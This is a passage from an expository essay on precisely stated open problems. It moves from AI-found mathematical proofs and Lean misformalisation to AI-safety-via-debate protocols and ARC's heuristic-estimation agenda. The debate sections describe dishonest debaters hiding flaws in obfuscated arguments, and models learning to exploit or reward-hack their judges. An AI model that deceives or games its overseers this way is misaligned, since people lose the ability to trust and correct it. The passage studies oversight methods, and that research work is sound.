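The limit on the degree is essential. Let p be 1 if more than half of 10,001 bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping a bit changes p only when the other 10,000 are exactly tied, which happens about 0.8% of the time. With more bits, every influence shrinks towards zero while the variance stays at 1/2. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the degree of p grows with the number of bits.

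Aaronson published the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2011. Reviewers pointed out that this part of the paper just reduced one unsolved problem to another. But the new problem didn't mention quantum mechanics, so experts on polynomials and Boolean functions could work on it, and many did. Aaronson even got the mathematician Terence Tao to spend an hour or two on it.

In November 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the conjecture. Aaronson, one of the two people who had posed it, worked through the whole proof, taking some standard facts on trust, and wrote that it was great. Soon afterwards Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in Lemma 5.3, and Keller and Klein withdrew the preprint. Because everyone agreed on what the proof had to establish, one bad lemma was enough to end the claim. But Aaronson had missed the problem, so even a precise criterion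 depends on careful checking.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. This time the proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have also reviewed the argument.

### Proving that nothing faster exists

The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n^3 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting large matrices into blocks and applying his method recursively takes about n^2.81 steps. Theorists have been lowering the exponent since.

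Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the recent history of the matrix multiplication exponent. Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, which can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Any such circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the school method.

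Gasarch had been ready to guess that 2.25 was optimal if nobody improved on it for a few weeks. It had never occurred to him that somebody would *prove* it. He compares this to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people long believed to be impossible with no idea what a proof would look like. Such a proof needs a fixed list of allowed moves, which for matrices are the four operations of arithmetic.

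According to the same list, the lower bound doesn't cover Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers. The exponent might still be 2 for those circuits.

### Fewer than one in ten

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems or 6% of those attempted, and special cases of another 27%. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

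The reported number of manuscripts varies. Fortnow gave it as 722 the day after the release and 712 two weeks later. OpenAI's announcement has no figure, but Leech and colleagues also counted 722.

OpenAI withdrew three of those manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on its construction. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for frontier mathematics. Dependence between manuscripts is a wider risk. For example, the release's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results in the release.

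Fortnow thought that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. The proofs included one that coin flips don't help a computer with very little memory (proportional to the logarithm of the input's length). But he noted that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP didn't change his mind, because it doesn't provide a technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. P versus NP is as precise as any other question in the table, and so are many of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI released nothing. People can use a success criterion to recognise a solution, but not to judge whether one is within reach.

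### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to people

A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. Lean's checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone who trusts the checker can skip the proof, even if it runs to hundreds of pages, and read only the definitions and the statement.

Mathematicians have started to rely on machine-checked proofs. Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how researchers working on the equations of fluid flow used Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they had written an explainable version of the proof. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because the Lean check hadn't finished.

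Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. About 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate, but Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some are much easier to check than others. One of the release's most striking theorems, about the Riemann zeta function, has a nine-line formal statement built on a standard library definition, which leaves little room for error.

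For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider did the comparison himself. He found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker running-time bound than the paper's, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. He could check this without judging the proof or having access to the model that found it.

A *misformalised statement* is a formal statement that differs from the question its author meant to ask. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives some examples. The OEIS (On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences) lists sequences of whole numbers, often with unproved conjectures about them. A Google DeepMind team had used AI to translate 492 of these conjectures into Lean. Adamczewski turned them into a benchmark, in which a model succeeds only if it proves the formal statement or its negation in Lean.

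The best model settled 147 of the 492 (30%) with a budget of $50 per attempt. Across all of Adamczewski's experiments, models settled 160. DeepMind's own system had previously settled 44. Adamczewski used the translations as he found them and warned the encyclopedia's contributors that some might be wrong.

They soon found cases. One conjecture was that a certain sequence has a value for every positive n, but the formal version covered all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. A model disproved the formal version for about $1 by taking n = 0. A second AI, which restated the proof in ordinary language, added that the argument didn't disprove the conjecture in the encyclopedia. In another case, contributor Antti Karttunen found that an AI agent had confused two sequences in a "disproof" that cost less than $1.

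Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5. He has a "vague impression" that most of the more expensive results address the intended statement, but he did not measure an error rate. The translations should be less risky than most because they mainly involve whole numbers and simple operations. Formal statements about more complicated objects depend on long chains of definitions, and a small mistake in any definition could change the meaning.

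Translation errors are also likely to be more common among the settled conjectures than in the whole collection, since a mistake often makes a statement easy to prove or disprove. Suppose that 5% of the 492 translations, about 25, were wrong and that the best model settled all of them. Then 17% of its 147 successes would settle a mistranslated statement instead of the original conjecture. These error rates are invented, but the real ones would not be hard to get. People who know the sequences could check the formal statements against the original entries in two random samples, one from the whole collection and one from the settled conjectures.

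### When the written question is easier than the intended one

Sometimes the translation into Lean is faithful but the original question contains a mistake. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August 2026 came from these problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 in Lean.

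Suppose we choose some whole numbers d, each at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can we write every large enough whole number as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once?

If the powers include d^0 = 1, the answer is yes, and the proof is short. List all the powers in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Suppose the terms so far add up to S and we can make every total up to S from them. If the next term N is at most S + 1, adding it lets us make every total up to S + N. So we only need to show that N is never more than S + 1.

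For each base d, the terms so far include every power of d below some power D, where D is at least N. These powers add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). By assumption, the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so adding over all the bases gives S ≥ N − 1. This completes the proof, which also covers small numbers.

Erdős had meant a harder problem. In his 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, the sums may not use the 1s. Each base then contributes one less to S, so the argument no longer guarantees that the next term is small enough. The bases also need to have no common factor, because if they were all multiples of 3, every sum would be too. Erdős posed the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and Aristotle proved the easy version that resulted.

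The Lean proof is correct, and it answers a question Erdős wrote. But it is an accidental case of the trick Kirk complained about in 2008, replacing a hard problem with an easier one that sounds the same. Lean could not have detected the substitution. Someone had to compare the version on the list of open problems with the 1996 paper and know why the difference mattered.

### Correct but unreadable

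Even a proof of exactly the right statement may explain very little. Before publishing its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand and check it. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the company's first version completely unreadable, and the group wrote a clearer one before the release. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper on the same problem labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

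Fortnow thought some of the complaints about OpenAI's writing were unfair, since people also write confusing proofs, especially in early versions. He hoped that people, perhaps working with AI, would produce simpler versions of the important results, as Dinur did for the PCP theorem. He found that Claude wrote up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model did.

Other mathematicians object to how companies obtain the results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an advisory group of leading mathematicians had asked developers to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but rejected this request. Some mathematicians doubted that they could build on the findings without access to the model, and OpenAI had released summaries of its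 reasoning for only ten results.

A proof that passes Lean's check may still give a reader no idea why the theorem is true. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the team around Williams plans to set up a working group to write a proof that people can read in full. The plan includes an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027.

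## Alignment questions posed as interactive proofs: debate between AI systems

Lean can check an answer only after somebody has written the question as a formal statement. Nobody can formally state what makes a legal contract fair or a research plan safe. The only test of such work is whether careful people would approve of it, and it may be too long or difficult for them to check. Some alignment researchers have tried to define this problem precisely using complexity theory, which has studied since the 1980s how a weak judge can check the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy source.

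### Questioning a prover

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an *interactive proof* as an exchange of messages in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. A good protocol has *completeness*, meaning a prover can get the verifier to accept any true statement, and *soundness*, meaning the verifier almost never accepts a false one, whatever the prover does.

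Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they don't, he has to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers can convince her that the colours differ even though she can't see the difference herself.

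Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier cover all of *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. A prover can therefore convince an ordinary computer that a network contains no clique of 300 people, although nobody knows of a short certificate for this.

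In alignment, the prover would be an AI system and the verifier a person. But Shamir's proof rewrites the computation as algebra, which requires an exact description of every step, and we have no such description of a step like "ask a person whether this clause is fair". Theorists model this kind of step as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Baker, Gill and Solovay's extra problem, whose answers every algorithm can look up, was also an oracle. Shamir's theorem is false for some oracles, so it doesn't carry over to tasks that depend on human judgement.

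### Adding an opponent

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate between AI systems to help people judge answers they can't check alone. They compared tasks that people can demonstrate to P, and tasks that people can only judge to NP. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person then has to judge whether it is real, which may take a further reply, and so on.

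Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, people can use the answers without running the debates. The proposal rests on a claim they called empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

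The theorem in "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If only one debater speaks, the answer is YES when some statement makes the judge accept, which gives NP. If a second debater replies, the answer is YES when some statement wins against every reply. This gives Σ₂, the level of the polynomial hierarchy in Lautemann's theorem. With polynomially many statements, debate can answer every question in PSPACE.

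The proof takes two sentences because a textbook theorem already describes PSPACE problems as games like debate. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had studied much the same mathematics in 1981 under other names. The paper's contribution was to connect this old game with a way of training AI systems, and the value of that connection depends on how well the game's assumptions match real training.

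One of the paper's examples shows how a short debate can settle a large question. Suppose one system, the proposer, claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks the proposer for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong, and the other system, the critic, picks a wrong one. They then repeat this with that half.

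| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Proposer's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 95–100 | 1 | 2 |
| 98–100 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |

The proposer is now committed to the claim that 100 is prime, which the judge can check. For numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes about 100 rounds, and the judge still only has to add and test a single number. The judge doesn't have to read most of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge only needs to check a number of places in the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

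The argument also works if the judge can consult an oracle, so adding an opponent restores what was lost by introducing the black box. However, the judge must be right about the last small claim, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might favour whatever they already believed. The critic must also always know which half contains the lie. For a claim about the number of primes up to 2^n, the best counting method the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about two weeks for n = 100, but more than 10^130 years for n = 1,000.

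"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with an image classifier. When the classifier saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar saw the whole image, committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable. Debate made the classifier's task easier by leaving it two digits to choose between instead of ten, but harder by letting the liar use whichever wrong digit worked best.

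### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates they had run between people on physics questions. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix one, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

A version of their example from logic shows how to hide an error. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement B that nobody can settle, and claim two things:

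1. If B is true, then F is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then F is true.

To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement B that nobody can settle and claim both "if B, then F" and "if not B, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. The debater can then split each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. Each true claim splits into two true ones, while the false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

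Suppose an argument has 1,000 subclaims, one of which is false, and the judge checks ten at random. The judge has a 1% chance of catching the error and would need 500 checks for a 50% chance. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument with 1,000 true steps, and in 99% of cases the judge's ten checks will look the same. A judge who accepts arguments in which nobody has found a flaw will therefore let false ones through, while a judge who rejects them will also reject true ones.

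Factoring gives a natural example. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A debater who insists the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can say which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest arguments, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

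The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only by assuming the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP but with a checker that may use randomness. In effect, the debater must be able to write out the whole argument.

### Limiting the honest side's work

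Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted this limit and asked how little the judge would then need to check. They measure a debate protocol by the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle, which stands for human judgement. Their definition also requires the side arguing for the correct answer to win with probability above 1/2, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This turns the 2018 hope about lies into a property that one can prove a protocol has.

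Suppose a problem takes T steps to solve with free access to human judgement, and each question to a person has length l. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a protocol exists with these costs, ignoring constant factors:

- the honest debaters need T log T steps;
- the judge needs l log T steps;
- the number of human judgements is constant, however large T is.

In this protocol, the proposer writes out every step of the computation, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A person judging a debate about a long contract during training might therefore see only one disputed clause. If the final answer is wrong, there must be a first step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and an honest critic can find it by redoing the work. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of each debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which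 makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second theorem allows them to disagree. In the paper's example, a system reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the prediction.

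Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long computation, so the theorem also requires that changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most δ always changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements is proportional to K², so if K is constant, it still doesn't depend on the length of the computation, T. But K can be as large as T, and checking the computation then takes more work than redoing it. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The team's Lean version of the theorem has different constants.

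The larger limitation is that the proposer has to write out an argument in which a person could check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. If its length grows with the cube of the original, 10,000 steps of reasoning become a trillion steps in the written argument. A practical protocol would have to check only part of the argument, as the 2018 game did, which again allows a flaw to stay hidden.

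### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's job. The opponent, now called the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. In the corrected version of July 2026, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question YES or NO, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is YES. The prover receives a small payment if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
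2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the current claim into q subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination, which implies a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false) on the current claim. If this verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the estimator pays the prover the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
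5. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine next. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with all payments multiplied by a fixed number ρ.
6. After d rounds of this, the current claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

To see why this helps, suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the main claim is false, which matches the estimator's earlier answer, so the prover earns nothing from step 4. It also gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages to zero.

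A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. If a correct proof has twelve necessary steps, the estimator can claim that one step is wrong but that it doesn't know which. Its estimate for each step is then only slightly off (92% instead of 100%), but it is completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, making each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are coordinated.

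For the twelve-step proof, ρ is 12, because a 1/12 chance of error in each step can overturn the conclusion every time. Now suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies find that a drug works, and eight of them do. Overturning two of the eight removes the majority. If we choose the two at random, each of the eight is wrong with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence is more stable than one that rests on a long chain.

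The main theorem has two parts. For completeness, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For soundness, every prover strategy has an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to

P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the fraction of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is an error tolerance that we can choose. A prover that is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can guarantee. The estimator is a circuit whose size is at most proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate may call the prover.

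From this the paper derives that a well-trained prover answers nearly all questions correctly, provided that:

- some strategy available to the prover can answer every subclaim that might come up, on nearly all questions;
- that strategy's way of breaking down the problem is stable on nearly all questions;
- people judge the simplest claims correctly;
- the number of subclaims per round stays small;
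- training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator gives a nearly optimal response to whatever the prover does.

If the second condition fails, honest provers lose along with dishonest ones, so *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the team's summary post, describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The protocol does not exclude the twelve-step proof outright, but with ρ as large as q, it saves no work over examining the whole argument.

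The guaranteed payoffs are also tiny. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096 per debate. To guarantee that 95% of answers are correct, η must be 100 times smaller than that, which makes the factor 1/η² in the estimator's size about 168 billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by describing a procedure for building it, but that procedure requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

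The first definition of stability, from June 2025, used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. Their replacement definition is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which theorists had already studied for Boolean functions. The fix does not address whether real arguments are stable.

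Chen, Kalai and Xi want to use a single prover because they object to debate's assumption that there are two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Others had proved that a single prover can't replace debate for every computation that uses an oracle, so Chen and colleagues consider two special cases. In one, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, whose algebraic structure the verifier can exploit. In the other, the computation is *robust*, a condition that, like stability, limits the effect of small errors. The result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, and 300 random checks will catch this about 95% of the time. The hard part is stopping the prover from adjusting its answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check.

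### What happens when models debate

The theorems are about equilibria, and experiments have to show whether training gets near them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with the full prover-estimator protocol. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. When they trained the smallest model for up to 100 rounds, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better.

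Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale was not the only cause. Their evidence doesn't establish this. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even when it had the passage. Models this weak don't meet the theorem's first condition. The debates were also too shallow for obfuscated arguments to arise, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

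Simpler forms of debate have done better with stronger models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues its case to the judge. On code, logic and mathematics problems, debate gave better results only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. The judge passed that level in three pairs: Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and a large Qwen3.5 model judged by a smaller one.

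In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected that judges would have to be above some threshold for debate to work, but they didn't know whether people were above it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some evidence that people and weaker models differ as judges. If this difference holds generally, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how well debate would work with human judges.

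Training adds another danger, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments in which a weaker language model, kept fixed during training, supplied the rewards. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could check the judge's decisions. When they trained a single system on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, both rose, according to the accompanying post of the same name. This is the most direct evidence so far for the original proposal, although people need debate for problems whose answers aren't already known.

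A July 2026 update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reports that training on debate games made answers more accurate but didn't stop debaters from learning to exploit the judge.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* studied the effect of optimisation without retraining any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated programming tasks, visual puzzles and Lean proofs before weaker judges, and the researchers sampled several candidate outputs and kept the best. With ten samples, accuracy rose by 20–40%. Longer debates reduced exploitation of the judge in settings where optimisation had caused it. But optimising both sides worked about as well as optimising only the proposer against a fixed critic. This result fits poorly with the theory, in which the opponent's ability to adapt is essential, though ten samples may be too few to test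 an equilibrium.

### A factor to remove and a word to define

The Alignment Project lists ten subproblems about debate. The first is to reduce the size of the estimator in prover-estimator debate. The size depends on several factors, including the number of subclaims, the depth of the debate and the error tolerance. A solution would remove one of these factors or prove that it is necessary.

The problem is stated precisely enough that someone who has never thought about AI safety could solve it, for example by replacing 2^(3q) with a polynomial in q, and any complexity theorist could check the proof. With q = 12, the present factor is about 69 billion, so a polynomial would noticeably improve the theorem. As of July 2026, the problem appeared to be open. The corrected paper still has the exponential factor, because the estimator must give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of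 answers, and it still lists matching lower bounds as an open problem.

The correction did change two other problems on the list. The fourth includes the question of whether the original definition of stability was right, and it was not. The third is whether the prover can choose where to look next using less accurate probability estimates. In the corrected proof, the prover has the estimator's full table of probabilities and only has to compare it with the right answers to the subclaims. The old wording therefore no longer fits well, though knowing all those answers is still a strong requirement.

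Anyone who had spent the previous year removing a factor from the 2025 theorem would have been improving a result with a faulty proof, even though they had a precise criterion for success.

The second item on the list is a protocol that again allows counterarguments, and the corrected paper still lists their absence as a limitation. The ninth concerns questions on which people are systematically wrong. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that more varied juries may reduce the risk. Their result clarifies the problem but doesn't provide the requested protocol.

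Other entries lack a definition, including one on honesty. The theorem promises correct answers, but an AI system can honestly give its best guess and still be wrong. If no available strategy finds the correct answer, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the prover will say. The Alignment Project would like a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness and still useful for safety. In its May 2025 agenda, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said it was starting with honesty partly because honesty is "relatively easy to be precise about", but the agenda also lists finding a formal definition of honesty as an open problem.

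The list's first guess is that a system is honest if no small circuit that can call on the system's own abilities does noticeably better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. The idea seems to be that a system shouldn't give answers it could recognise as wrong.

Cryptographers often test a definition on simple cases, which is useful here. Suppose a system gives its best guess on 100 questions and gets all 50 easy ones right but only 30 of the 50 hard ones. A circuit that marks every answer to a hard question as "probably wrong" flags all 20 wrong answers and only 30 of the 80 right ones, which is far better than chance. Under a literal reading of the definition, this system is dishonest, although it never hid anything.

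One possible repair is to compare only runs on the same question, but this would not cover a system that gives the same wrong answer every time. Another is to let the system state its confidence and count it as dishonest only if the circuit can improve on that statement, but this would require a theorem about stated probabilities instead of YES/NO answers. Somebody has to choose one of these repairs or find a better one before outsiders can start proving theorems about honesty.

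## Alignment questions posed about a network's internals: estimation, coincidence and backdoors

The judge in a debate sees only what the AI systems say, but whoever runs a neural network can also read its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In principle, how often the network will do something dangerous could be calculated from its weights, even if it never does so in tests, but nobody knows how to do this for a network with billions of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has spent years trying to state this task as a mathematical problem.

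The Alignment Research Center is looking for explanations that only have to help an algorithm calculate how a network behaves on average. As *Competing with sampling* describes them, these explanations may be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person.

### Estimates that a new argument can change

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with the way mathematicians guess at things they can't prove. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true for about one x in 85, so we expect 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. But if x is a large prime, x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. After smaller corrections in the other direction, the estimate rises by about a third,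 to 1.6. The actual number is four, which isn't very surprising for such a short range.

The *presumption of independence* is the rule that, if we don't know how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY by multiplying their separate averages. The rule can fail badly. For example, it predicts about 1.2 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in every such pair is even, so there are none above 2. Anyone who notices this has to revise the estimate. A proof can't be overturned in this way, but it is much harder to find because it must rule out every relation between X and Y that could matter, including those nobody has thought of.

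Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that reasons like this, which they called a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. It always gives an answer and revises it as new arguments arrive, whereas the proof checker Lean accepts a claim only when given a complete proof.

They listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of X + Y should be the sum of its estimates of X and Y, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. The first of these requirements rules out an estimator that always answers with the midpoint of whatever bounds anyone has proved. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to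 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties were also informal, because nobody had defined when an argument is "irrelevant" or when it gives a "reason" to think two quantities are related. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), added the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

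The 2022 paper also proposed testing candidates on examples where experts already agree on the answer. An estimator passes if some formal version of the experts' argument brings its estimate close to the right number, and no misleading arguments can then move the estimate away. Because an estimator could pass by storing the answers, the team planned to keep a private set of test examples. Edmonds also began with agreed cases, but the private set makes the success criterion depend on a list that only the people who posed the problem can see.

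They suggested logical circuits with random inputs as a simpler setting. Suppose one gate outputs 1 when bits z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and another outputs 1 when z₁ is 0 and z₃ is 1. Each outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If a third gate outputs 1 only when both of the others do, multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate of 1/16. An argument that the two gates need opposite values of z₁ should lower the estimate to 0. Nobody knew how to define a way of doing this consistently for large circuits with many overlapping relations.

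### The no-coincidence conjecture

This approach assumes that when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, someone could in principle point out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the predicted 10%, we would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

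In 2025, Eric Neyman set out a formal version of the no-coincidence principle in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC had formulated this version two years earlier, and the forum copy of the post calls belief in it at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's whole agenda.

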